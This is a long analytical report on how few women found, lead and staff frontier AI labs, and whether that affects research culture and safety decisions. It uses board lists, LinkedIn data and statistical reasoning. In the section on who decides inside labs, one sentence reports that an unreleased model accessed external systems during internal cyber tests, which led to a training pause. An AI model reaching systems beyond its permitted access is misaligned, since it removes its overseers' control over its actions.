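# Gender imbalance in the leadership of frontier AI labs and its effects on research culture and the safety debate

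## What is claimed about gender at the top of AI, and what would have to be true?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Men make up most of their founders and hold most of their board seats, executive posts and technical jobs. Men also predominate in the wider AI industry. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) reports that women make up 22% of the AI workforce worldwide and hold under 14% of executive positions.

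Since at least 2016, critics have argued that the gender imbalance at the top of AI matters to everyone, not only to the women who miss out on the jobs. They say a narrow group of people notices only some of the dangers and builds products that suit people like themselves. Others think the make-up of the leadership matters only in certain circumstances, or hardly at all compared with money and competition. Much of this disagreement is about facts, so evidence should be able to settle at least part of it. But people often state the claim so loosely that it is hard to tell what evidence would count against it.

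### Who decides inside a frontier lab

"Leadership" here means founders, board directors and top executives. The technical staff below them are the research leads, researchers and engineers who build the models, and many labs give them all the title "member of technical staff". They rarely have a formal vote on company policy, but leaders depend on what the technical staff choose to test and report.

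The decisions at stake are what to train, when to release it, what the model should refuse to do, and how much money, staff and computing power to spend on safety. Under OpenAI's published release procedure, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. When OpenAI announced that this committee would become independent, it named four members: a machine learning professor, a technology founder, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony and the only woman. Decisions about training can matter just as much. By August 2026 OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests,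 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic divides power differently, between its seven co-founders and a separate trust. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the six other co-founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power. The filing creates five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust, not the co-founders, picks most of the board, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. Before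 the share sale, the trust elected four of the seven directors, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Board members, founders with controlling votes and department heads have very different powers. Two labs could therefore report the same share of women in leadership but differ greatly in how much those women can decide.

### The causal chain

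The strong claim is that having few women at the top of frontier labs changes what AI does to the world. For that to be true, three things have to hold:

- Having few women in leadership narrows the range of perceptions among the people who decide: what they notice, what worries them, whose needs they think of.
- The narrower range leads them to different decisions about training, release, refusals or safety spending.
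- Those decisions lead to different outcomes for users or for the world at large.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The women and men who run labs might see risks in much the same way, in which case there would be no difference in views to affect a lab's decisions. They might see risks differently, but the women might lack the votes to act on their views. Or a lab might delay a dangerous model because a woman objected, only for a rival to release an equivalent one a month later.

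*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how the links can fail in practice. The researchers asked about 400 machine learning engineers, 71% of them men, to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Some engineers received training data with realistic gaps in who it covered, and others received data without those gaps. Two more groups received the data with gaps plus a reminder about bias, and one of those groups also received a plain-language guide to correcting it. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

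Flawed data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that women's code was less biased than men's. But algorithms written by people of the same gender tended to err on the same predictions, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

This result partly supports the strong claim and partly counts against it. The women's work contained something the men's lacked, but that did not make the women's own products fairer. The benefit appeared only when somebody combined the women's work with the men's. Around 80% of the subjects were doing graded homework for a training course, so the result is at best weak evidence about how executives decide whether to release a model.

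### Three positions

**The makeup of a team shapes its judgement and products.** Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, gave this view its best-known label in a 2016 *New York Times* essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that AI will reflect the values of its makers, so it matters who designs it and who sits on company boards. The essay also suggested that affluent white men worried about superintelligence partly because they had less to fear from the discrimination AI systems were already producing. This argument was an early sign of the later split between AI ethics and AI safety.

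In *Discriminating Systems* (2019), written for the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, West, Whittaker and Crawford argue that the lack of diversity in AI companies and the bias in AI products are "two versions of the same problem", though people usually treat them separately. They argue that both harm the same groups, and that discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools reinforce each other. They therefore consider it futile to correct one biased system at a time, and their remedies include putting more women and people of colour in senior posts across all departments.

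West and colleagues' leading example is a hiring tool that Amazon built to rank job candidates by learning from its past hires. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers tried to fix this, and Amazon eventually dropped the tool. This is good evidence that a lopsided workforce can affect a product. But the effect came through the data, so it doesn't depend on the engineers having perceived the world in a male way, and a team of women training on the same records could have built the same tool. *Discriminating Systems* is mainly a review of existing research, and its case for the loop rests on examples like this one. It does not compare the products of mixed teams with those of all-male ones.

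Later statements of the view have the same gap. Cupać writes that the lack of women in AI engineering and leadership is one reason why AI systems reproduce patriarchal patterns, but does not test this claim. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with professionals from four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees described diverse colleagues as helping to spot bias and as a safeguard against it. This is evidence of what practitioners believe about their own teams, but the study did not measure whether the more diverse teams shipped less biased software.

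Crawford also says, in a *Wall Street Journal* piece excerpted by the AI Now Institute, that the designers of AI systems are in some ways the people least trained to think about the problems. Hiring more women with the same computer science degrees would not fix that.

**It matters only under certain conditions.** Cupać cites *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) in support of the strong claim, but the paper is more guarded and emphasizes what diversity *can* do. It separates demographic diversity (variety in traits such as gender, race and age) from cognitive diversity (variety in knowledge, methods and approaches to a problem), and describes two ways demographic diversity might help a group think.

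Diversity may affect a group's decisions in two ways. First, people with different lives may bring different knowledge, which helps on complex or creative tasks but does little for simple or tightly scripted ones. Second, diversity can help a group draw out and test the information scattered among its members, even when differences in knowledge and outlook do not follow demographic lines. People who look alike tend to assume that they share information and opinions, so they leave things unsaid, keep dissent to themselves and check each other's claims less carefully. Visible differences weaken those habits. A lab's decisions could therefore change even if women and men perceive risk in the same way, which complicates the chain above.

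Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that, across reviews pooling many studies, diversity's overall effect on group performance ranges from positive to slightly negative. Results tend to be better where power is fairly evenly spread and leaders value inclusion. Diverse groups can also feel less comfortable and take longer to agree, even while getting more answers right. On this view, the effect of having women in a frontier lab's leadership depends on how many there are, what authority they have and whether their roles involve the decision in question, so one woman with no vote on releases might change nothing.

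**Incentives, competition and selection matter far more than leaders' gender.** This position draws more on general thinking about firms than on writing about gender. Leaders of a frontier lab have less freedom than they appear to, because if they hold a model back, they risk losing customers, staff and investors to a rival that does not. Law limits their choices further. OpenAI (2026), for instance, has published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has also called for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which fits the idea that no lab can easily make that decision alone. If the pressures are this strong, changing who leads the labs should make little difference.

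The argument is weaker where leaders have protected themselves from those pressures. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's voting structure could shield long-term research from demands for quicker returns, and that it leaves judgements about safety and acceptable uses to a small group. The members' own views matter more as the group becomes more insulated. OpenAI's pause also shows that a lab can stop a major training run while competing with other labs, but it did so only after an incident, and nobody knows whether different executives would have acted sooner.

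The argument from selection is separate from the argument from incentives, though the same people often make both. According to the selection argument, women who reach the top of a lab have passed through the same filters as the men, and so think much as the men do. If that is right, the case that more women leaders would change a lab fails at its first step, because there is little difference in outlook for competition to override.

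### The fairness argument

The simplest case for change is that excluding women from powerful and well-paid work is unjust, and none of this affects that argument. West and colleagues say that the harm to excluded people is reason enough to act, and only then turn to the effects on AI systems. The fairness argument would be just as strong if women ran labs exactly as men do, but the injustice of an imbalance is not evidence that it makes AI more dangerous.

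Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against letting the argument from results displace the argument from justice. The "business case" for diversity treats a homogeneous group as normal and implies that newcomers, but not the men already there, must justify their presence by improving performance.

The fairness argument has its own factual premises. If it rests on equal opportunity, it matters whether barriers or free choices produce the gap, and whether AI leaders should be compared with the whole population or only with people who have the relevant training. A related argument holds that people who must live with a technology should have a say in it, whatever their qualifications. This argument implies a comparison with the whole population, and it also doesn't require women to decide differently from men.

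### Effect sizes and selection effects

Arguments about how women and men differ usually rest on differences between averages, which are easy to read too much into. Researchers often report the gap as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average).

Suppose both groups follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. The curves cross halfway between the two averages, at a distance of *d*/2 from each. The area that they share consists of one tail from each curve, so

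overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For *d* = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, Φ(−0.1) is about 0.46 and the overlap is about 92%. Pick one person at random from each group, and the member of the higher-scoring group comes out ahead with probability Φ(*d*/√2), or about 56% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%.

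If women scored 0.2 standard deviations higher than men on some measure of caution, replacing four men on an all-male board of eight with women would raise the board's mean caution by 0.1 standard deviations on average. This assumes that everyone is drawn at random from the population. But chance alone makes the means of eight-person boards vary with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At any one lab, which individuals got the seats would matter much more than how many of them were women. The shift might still be visible across hundreds of boards.

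Lab leaders can differ greatly from the general population because of who enters the field and who is chosen to lead, which is called a selection effect. Suppose the same 0.2 gap applies to comfort with risky technology, with men scoring higher, and that only people at least one standard deviation above the male average are willing to work at a frontier lab. About 16% of men and 11.5% of women would meet that threshold. Among them, the gap between the averages would shrink to about 0.04 on the original scale, and both the women and the men would be far more comfortable with risk than the public is.

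A survey of the general population could find a real difference between women and men that selection has almost erased among the people who run labs. Selection can also widen a gap. If a lab recruited women mainly to work on safety and men mainly to build products, its women might look much more cautious than its men because it had recruited them for different jobs.

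## How many women lead and staff the leading AI labs?

Women make up between 12% and 34% of the people in AI, depending on who is counted. The figures closest to the frontier labs fall in the lower half of that range. Women held about one in eight founding positions at the best-known labs, and in 2024 they made up about 18% of the people building OpenAI's technology. Most of the other widely quoted percentages cover thousands of companies that employ AI specialists, so they describe the wider industry better than the labs themselves.

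### Founders, directors and executives

Founders are the easiest group to count because the list doesn't change when people leave. A dash in the last column of this table means that the table gives no dated count, not that no women hold senior posts.

| Lab | Founded | Women among founders | Directors and top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2 of 11 | Sarah Friar, finance chief (August 2026); 1 woman among 4 on the board's safety committee (2024) |
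| Anthropic | 2021 | 1 of 7 | 2 women among 7 directors (May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 0 of 3 | Lila Ibrahim became its first chief operating officer; no independent board |
| Meta's AI division | Grew inside Meta | Not applicable | No independent board |
| xAI | 2023 | 0 of 12 | – |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | 2 of 6 | Mira Murati, chief executive (2025) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0 of 1 | – |
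| Moonshot AI | 2023 | 0 of 3 | – |

That makes 43 founding places, of which women took five, or 12%. Elon Musk and John Schulman are each counted twice because both helped found OpenAI and then another lab. Without Thinking Machines, which Murati started after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer, women took three of 37 places, or 8%.

Women who co-found a lab do not always stay to run it. The two women among OpenAI's founders, Vicki Cheung and Pamela Vagata, left years ago. Daniela Amodei, by contrast, is one of the seven Anthropic co-founders who will share a majority of the company's votes after it goes public.

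Anthropic's board is the easiest to list in full from recent information. An organisation chart that the technology news site The Information updated in May 2026 shows seven directors: Daniela and Dario Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, and four men from outside the company. Two of the seven, or 29%, are women. The board is so small that this share would fall to 17% if Razavi left and nobody replaced her. The chart also lists one woman, Kanika Bahl, among the five trustees of the body that picks most of the board, but that part may be out of date.

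Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division answer to their parent companies' boards, which also oversee other businesses such as advertising and phones. The number of women on those boards is therefore a poor guide to who runs AI research.

### The departures at OpenAI

An executive count can go out of date within months, as happened at OpenAI. In *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, Hinchliffe (2026) followed the careers of four prominent women the company hired as it built up its commercial side. Fidji Simo led commercial applications and later nearly the whole business side. Sarah Friar became finance chief, Kate Rouch marketing chief, and Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, chief revenue officer. By August 13, 2026, about two years after the hiring began, only Friar was still in her original role.

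Simo and Rouch left their roles for health reasons, though Simo stayed on as an adviser. Dresser was stepping down after less than a year, reportedly to pursue other opportunities. Men were leaving too, including Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had announced his exit the week before.

Hinchliffe notes that the women's successors were all men. Dali Rajic, the president of the security company Wiz, took over from Dresser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took on many of Simo's responsibilities, while some went to Friar and others to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Two-thirds of the organisation had reported up to Simo, so her exit moved far more authority from a woman to men than a count of job titles shows.

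Three departures out of four are too few to show that women leave OpenAI's leadership faster than men do. A comparison would need the start and end dates of every senior executive, male or female. Two departures for health reasons are also poor evidence about how the company treats women.

The kind of work these women did may matter more. All four ran commercial or financial functions, and none ran research or safety testing. Hinchliffe observes that women also continue to lead finance at other AI companies, including Ruth Porat and Anat Ashkenazi at Google and the finance chiefs of Nvidia and Oracle. A lab could have several women in its top team and still have only men directing the people who train and test its models. Women's roles were a little different one level down at OpenAI, where Joy Jiao had just become head of life sciences under Brockman and Ashley Alexander led consumer products.

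### Boards across California's AI industry

The largest study of women on AI company boards comes from the office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the wife of California's governor, working with the data company Crunchbase and a group called Illumyn Impact. They examined 140 of the best-funded private AI companies based in the state. Women held 15% of the board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women (Hinchliffe, 2025, *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*).

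These two findings sound like separate problems, but the second largely follows from the first. Suppose that a typical board has five seats, and that each seat goes to a woman with probability *p*, whoever holds the others. Then the chance of an all-male board is

(1 − *p*)⁵.

For *p* = 0.15 this gives 44%, close to what the study found. The calculation also fits the subgroups. Among companies that had raised between $50 million and $99 million, women held 9% of the seats, which implies 62% all-male boards, and the study found 62%. Among those that had raised more than $100 million, women held 19%, which implies 35%, and the study found 32%. The calculation assumes five seats per board, but the fit suggests that whatever keeps women's overall share so low is enough to explain the all-male boards.

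Hinchliffe reads the difference between smaller and larger companies as a sign that boards become more mixed as companies grow. Better-funded companies often want directors who know about operations and sales, and may find more women with that background. This is plausible, but the study compared different companies at a single point in time, so the better-funded ones might have had more women directors from the start.

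A more direct reason for the low share is how private companies fill their boards. Founders and investors hold most of the seats, and both groups are mostly men. Boards then tend to recruit people they already know. Anthropic's 29% is well above the 19% average for companies that have raised over $100 million, but one of its two women directors is a founder and the other an investor, so its share also depends on who the founders and investors are.

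### What LinkedIn's 13% counts

In August 2026 LinkedIn published two related analyses of its members' careers, one covering women in AI leadership across 27 countries and the other covering AI hiring, pay and education in the US. The most widely reported result was that women hold only 13% of a class of executive jobs that journalists described in at least four different ways.

LinkedIn uses the phrase "C-suite AI leadership roles at AI companies". The C-suite consists of chief officers, such as the chief executive and chief technology officer. An AI company is one where at least 10% of the workforce are "AI talent", meaning people who hold or have held an AI occupation, or who show at least two AI engineering skills on their profile. The analysis leaves out companies with fewer than 50 LinkedIn members.

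So the 13% figure covers only executive AI jobs at AI companies, not every chief officer's job there. The journalist Josie Cox includes both conditions, referring to executive AI roles at companies with enough AI jobs. Human Resources Director's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* (2026) instead describes the 13% as a share of all C-suite positions at AI companies, and HR Brew's description is similar. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, writes of "tech-related" C-suite positions, which is closer but vaguer.

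The insurance trade magazine Carrier Management words the result differently again, saying that women with AI backgrounds held 13% of executive positions in the industry. Taken literally, this would be a very different result. If half of all executives at AI companies had AI backgrounds, for example, it would mean that women made up 26% of the executives with those backgrounds, not 13%.

The distinction matters for the frontier labs because OpenAI hired its senior women into finance, marketing and sales. The 13% figure probably excludes finance chiefs, male or female, who have no AI background, so women's share of all executive jobs at AI companies could be higher. LinkedIn's narrower measure may still be more useful for studying who directs research.

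The 13% figure for AI companies compares with about 19% elsewhere, according to Carrier Management, which also cites a World Economic Forum estimate that women hold 22% of C-suite jobs in technology, information and media. But an earlier World Economic Forum (2025) white paper puts women's share of the C-suite in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at 12.2%, so AI may be no worse than technical fields in general. These estimates use different definitions, which alone could explain a gap of a few points.

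LinkedIn also sets a low threshold for what counts as an AI company. Its analysis covered roughly 15,000 companies, according to Carrier Management, so the average would still round to 13% whether the handful of frontier labs had twice the typical share of women executives or none.

### Where the drop occurs

Women's share of AI jobs falls sharply only in the C-suite. At AI companies, women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs, as Cox reports, and 27% of all AI jobs, according to Carrier Management, but only 13% of C-suite positions. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), citing the LinkedIn report, states that women make up 31.2% of AI leaders at director level and above, compared with 38.5% of leaders overall. The 31.2% figure appears to include AI leaders at companies outside the AI industry, which would explain why it is higher than the entry-level figure for AI companies.

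The big drop therefore comes at the last step. But these figures compare people at different career stages rather than tracking one generation over time. Today's chief officers mostly entered the field years ago, when fewer women worked in it. WomenTech Network puts women's share of AI talent on LinkedIn at about 26% in 2016 and 30% in 2022, a change too small to explain a fall from 27% to 13% by itself.

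LinkedIn summarises its findings as a "triple penalty", with an estimate for each part:

- Women's share is 15.3 percentage points lower in C-suite roles than in jobs below executive level.
- It is 9.7 points lower in AI roles than in other roles.
- It is 5.2 points lower at AI companies than at comparable companies elsewhere.

Each estimate holds other recorded factors constant, such as country and type of role. For instance, if AI companies cluster in countries where few women do paid work, that should not affect the estimate for AI companies.

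WomenTech Network warns that the three penalties are not additive and describe different parts of the pipeline (the pool of people from which companies usually fill a post). Their sum is about 30 points. Women make up 44% of the global workforce in another LinkedIn study, according to Business Chief's *Women's Leadership Growth Stalls Across Global Markets*, and subtracting 30 points from that gives 14%, almost exactly the share LinkedIn found. The 44% also comes from a different dataset, so the match may be luck.

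"Penalty" is a loaded word for these gaps, which remain after the analysts have allowed for the factors they could record. Discrimination could cause them, and so could differences in training, experience or preference that a LinkedIn profile doesn't capture.

Some press accounts also misreported the estimates. Burleigh wrote that women's representation in AI roles is "10% lower" than elsewhere, but the gap is ten percentage points. A fall from 40% to 30% is ten percentage points, or 25%. HR Brew presented the 15 points as the gap between C-suites at AI companies and those at comparable firms, but it is the gap between C-suite jobs and more junior ones. The AI and non-AI C-suites differ by only about six points.

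Even the number of countries is unclear. LinkedIn gives 27 in its headline but 24 in its note on methods. WomenTech Network gives 27 for the C-suite figure and 24 for the penalties and the director-level shares, which suggests that some calculations used fewer countries.

Business Chief reports a LinkedIn study in which women hold 31% of all leadership positions worldwide. LinkedIn's August study also gives a figure of 31%, but for women's share of AI leaders, and it puts their share of all leaders at 38.5%. The two studies evidently define leadership differently, so comparing the two 31% figures would wrongly suggest that women are as well represented among AI leaders as among leaders overall.

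### Technical staff

Women made up 26% of people hired into AI jobs in the US in 2025, and 50% of those hired into other jobs. Their share was 18% for the title "member of technical staff", 20% for heads of AI and 26% for directors of AI.

All these figures are shares of new hires, but Human Resources Director and Burleigh both reported the last three as if they were shares of everyone already in those jobs. LinkedIn has a separate figure for people who already hold the technical title. According to WomenTech Network, women's share of that group in the US fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026.

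Hiring can lower women's share of staff even while the number of women grows. Suppose a company has 100 technical staff, 23 of them women, and hires 200 more, of whom 18% are women. It now has 59 women, but their share has fallen from 23% to just under 20%. In a fast-growing field, recent hires soon make up most of the staff. If women continue to make up 18% of new hires, and leave at the same rate as men, their share will settle near 18%.

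Pay tends to be higher where there are fewer women. The median advertised salary for a member of technical staff was $223,000 in 2026, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). For data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, it was $51,000, and about half of the new annotators were women. LinkedIn did not compare women's and men's pay within the same job, so these figures don't show whether employers pay women less for the same work.

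None of this is a headcount for a particular lab, because many other technology companies also use the title "member of technical staff". In May 2024, the data company Glass.ai examined company websites and thousands of LinkedIn profiles for Bloomberg Opinion. It found that 122 (18%) of the 686 OpenAI staff whose jobs involved building AI systems were women, the columnist Parmy Olson reported. That was the lowest share among the leading firms in the survey. A similar survey a year earlier found that women made up 12% of OpenAI's research staff.

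Olson treats the rise from 12% to 18% as an improvement, and it probably was, but the two surveys may not have covered the same people. The earlier one refers to research staff and the later one to everyone who builds AI systems. Both are more than two years old, and frontier labs are much larger now. Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 by May 2026, according to The Information. The LinkedIn hiring data are newer, but they cover US employers in general. They are consistent with OpenAI's share having stayed near 18%, but they are not evidence that it did.

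Google's pay data provide more indirect evidence. UK law requires employers with at least 250 staff to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay, and Google's *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26* covers about 7,700 people. Women's mean hourly pay was 9% lower than men's, compared with 12% lower the year before, and their median hourly pay was 11% lower. The mean gap in bonuses and shares was 43%. Google attributes the gaps to having too few women in senior leadership and in engineering and technical roles, where pay is higher and employees typically receive more shares.

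This confirms the imbalance exists inside Google, but you can't work out a headcount from a pay gap. Suppose women and men earn the same in the same job, half the men have technical jobs, and those jobs pay £75 an hour while others pay £50. A 9% gap would then mean about 28% of the women have technical jobs. If technical jobs paid £100, the same gap would mean about 37% do. The report also gives no separate figure for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

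### Why the figures run from 12% to 34%

Each of these percentages answers a different question.

| Women's share | Who is in the count | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | AI researchers | Worldwide, an older UNESCO estimate | WomenTech Network |
| 13% | C-suite AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, published 2026 | LinkedIn |
| 15% | Directors of 140 private AI companies | California, 2025 | Hinchliffe |
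| 18% | Staff building AI systems at OpenAI | May 2024 | Olson |
| 18% | People hired as members of technical staff | US, 2025 | LinkedIn |
| 26% | People hired into AI jobs | US, 2025 | LinkedIn |
| 30.5% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | Worldwide, 2024 | WomenTech Network |
| 34.3% | AI professionals on LinkedIn | US, 2025 | WomenTech Network |

The top figure comes from LinkedIn data in the Stanford AI Index 2026, an annual collection of statistics about the field. The US share is higher than those of the UK (30.3%), India (30.6%) and Germany (25.1%). Across 41 countries, the share ranges from 23.4% in Brazil to 42.0% in Romania, and the ratios have hardly changed since 2016.

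The biggest reason the estimates differ is how broadly each source defines AI work. Stanford's 34% figure covers people across the whole economy whose profiles mark them as AI talent, including many who have never trained a large model. In 2022, women were 40% of AI talent in education but 25% in technology, information and media, according to figures listed by WomenTech Network. Frontier labs belong to the second group, so 34% almost certainly overstates women's share of their technical staff.

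The 34.3% and the 26% both come from LinkedIn data on the US in 2025. They differ partly because the first covers everyone with an AI profile, while the second covers people who started an AI job that year. A hospital administrator with two AI skills belongs to the first group but not the second. The gap is therefore not proof that women's share is about to fall.

**Guesses about gender.** Profiles and websites often don't state a person's gender, so analysts have to infer it, usually from a first name or from pronouns. Mistakes in both directions might seem to cancel out, but they don't when one group is much smaller. If *p* is women's true share and analysts misclassify a fraction *e* of each gender, the share they observe is

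*p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*).

For a group that is mostly men, the second term is positive, so random mistakes make women look more numerous than they are. With an error rate of 5%, an observed share of 18% would correspond to a true share of about 14%. For OpenAI in 2024, that would mean 97 women instead of 122. The Glass.ai survey has no public error rate, so these figures only illustrate the effect and shouldn't be read as corrected counts. Mistakes could be more common than usual at AI labs, because many AI researchers are Chinese, and Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet often don't indicate gender.

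None of the figures in the table measures how many non-binary people work at the labs. Google states that its pay report cannot include all its employees because it covers only those who identify as men or women, and inferring gender from names has the same limitation. This probably changes the percentages very little, since 0.1% of computing faculty at North American universities identified as non-binary in 2021, according to WomenTech Network.

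Counts of companies can mislead more than counts of people. According to PitchBook, an investment data firm, US companies with at least one woman founder raised $73.6 billion in 2025, or 27.7% of the country's venture capital by value. WomenTech Network points out that more than $30 billion of this went to Anthropic and Scale AI. All of Anthropic's funding was included because one of its seven founders is a woman, so the total is a poor measure of how much money women control.

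### What outsiders still can't count

Decisions about safety depend on the people who sit on release committees, run evaluations and set the research budget, and a company-wide percentage doesn't show how many of them are women. According to WomenTech Network, current evidence cannot establish women's representation on AI governance, safety and model-evaluation teams, or the rates of promotion and departure between entry-level AI jobs and the C-suite. Team figures are needed to check whether labs recruit women mainly for safety work, and promotion and departure rates are needed to tell whether women leave before they reach the top or never had the same chance of promotion.

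More public filings will only partly show how many women lead and staff the labs. A company that sells shares to the US public must name its directors and executive officers, so outsiders can count the women among them, as they now can at Anthropic. But US securities rules do not require the company to publish the gender of its research staff. Independent trackers have not supplied this information either. The research group Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page describes databases on the labs' revenue, funding, staff numbers and computing power, and a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but nothing on the gender of staff.

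The evidence for the Chinese labs is even thinner. In *全球AI职位Offer超7成被男性拿下，“阴阳失调”的AI风口？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a recruiter who worked for an AI agent company estimates that women were perhaps under 10% of the candidates she met for technical AI jobs. This is one person's recollection and concerns applicants rather than staff, so it doesn't show the share of women at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

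Education is the only other trait with solid numbers. In the US, 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, and LinkedIn puts the share above 95% among heads of AI, directors of AI and members of technical staff. Race and nationality are much harder to determine, because none of the counts of lab leaders or technical staff above separates white women from women of colour, or people who grew up in the US from those who moved there to work. If a lab doubled its share of women by hiring more graduates of the same few universities, every figure in the table would show a gain in diversity.

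## Why are there so few women at the top?

Few women take the degrees that frontier labs usually recruit from. This explains a good part of the imbalance among technical staff, but much less of the imbalance among executives. The other explanations concern what people want to study, how employers hire and promote, who leaves, and who can start a company. Most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI, because the labs publish almost nothing about their hiring and promotion.

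### Choosing a pool

To test whether an employer hires too few women, you compare the share of women among its hires with the share among people who could have done the job. In AI, the result depends heavily on who you count as able to do the job.

New AI doctorates are the narrowest pool of candidates. US universities awarded 295 in 2024, including 51 (17.3%) to women, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex*. Women made up a similar share, 18%, of the people US employers hired as members of technical staff in 2025. But women are 34.3% of US AI professionals on LinkedIn, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so employers hired only about half as many women as you would expect from that wider pool.

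Suppose that an employer hires 200 technical staff and that 36 of them (18%) are women. Each pool gives a different verdict on the same hires:

| US pool | Women's share | Women expected among 200 hires | Actual hires compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New doctorates in AI, 2024 | 17.3% | 35 | 1 more |
| New doctorates in data mining and machine learning, 2024 | 20.9% | 42 | 6 fewer |
| New doctorates in computer science, 2024 | 23.8% | 48 | 12 fewer |
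| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 27.7% | 55 | 19 fewer |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, 2025 | 34.3% | 69 | 33 fewer |

Neither end of the table matches a frontier lab well. People with doctorates in AI are too narrow a pool, because labs also hire mathematicians, physicists and people with no doctorate. Stanford HAI reports that only 42% of even the US authors and inventors, whom a data company identified from their papers, datasets and models, hold a PhD. LinkedIn's pool is too wide because it covers the whole economy. Comparisons with the three pools in between suggest a shortfall of 6 to 19 women in 200 hires. That would be a real gap, but it wouldn't show whether the employer turned women down or fewer of them applied.

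The close match between 17.3% and 18% is also partly chance. Women's share of AI doctorates was 16.2% in 2021, according to WIA Report's *The Wide Gender Gap in Doctoral Degree Awards in Specific Academic Disciplines* (2022), and 20.4% in 2023, according to its *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024). There are so few graduates that nine more women in 2024 would have brought the share back to about 20%. The labs also recruit abroad. Stanford HAI notes that women earned an average of 29% of computing doctorates in 2023 across the countries in an OECD comparison, which leaves out China and India.

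A pool comparison also doesn't explain any shortage of women in the pool itself. If schools steer girls away from computing, or women abandon doctorates because of how their departments treat them, an employer with very few women can match the pool exactly and appear not to be at fault.

### Interests and career choice

Perhaps fewer women want to do this kind of work. The best-known evidence is *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009), which pooled results from 47 vocational interest questionnaires covering about 500,000 people. Men leaned more towards working with things and women towards working with people. The effect size (*d* = 0.93) is large by the standards of psychology, though the two groups' distributions overlap by about 64%.

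A gap that large in interest in things could produce the imbalance in AI without any discrimination. Suppose equal numbers of women and men could enter the field, but only those whose interest in things is above the male average do. Half the men and about 18% of the women would qualify, making the field 26% women. If the threshold were one standard deviation higher, the field would be 14% women. Most of the estimates of women's share of technical AI work fall between those two figures.

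But you can get almost any share of women by moving the threshold, and the result also depends on which interest you measure. Su and colleagues found a gap of 1.11 for engineering but only 0.34 for mathematics. With the mathematics figure, the same two thresholds would make women 42% or 36% of the field. The interests explanation therefore works much better if AI research attracts people the way engineering does, but AI research has elements of both fields.

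*Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026) argues that education and career preferences account for much of the gap, while accepting that some discrimination exists. Bowman cites figures showing that 27% of young women would consider a career in technology, compared with 62% of young men. The difference therefore starts before anyone applies to a lab. But many young women also report that nobody has ever mentioned a technology career to them, so their answers may partly reflect what adults have suggested.

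Interests can also change faster than any inborn difference could. Women earned about 37% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in the mid-1980s and only about 18% by 2010. In *Ambient Belonging* (2009), Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues tested whether a room's decor affects interest in the subject. They showed students a computer science room containing either *Star Trek* posters and video games or nature posters and phone books. In the second room, women were as interested in computer science as men were. The experiment measured stated interest on one occasion, not career choices, but it suggests that some women dislike the image of computing more than the work.

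The doctorate figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Women earned 43.8% of the 2024 doctorates in data science and data analytics, more than twice their share in data mining and machine learning, despite the overlap in methods. They earned only 22.5% of those in music theory and composition and 17.9% of those in biblical studies, though neither field has much to do with machines. Defenders of the interests explanation could reply that data science attracts women because its graduates often study people.

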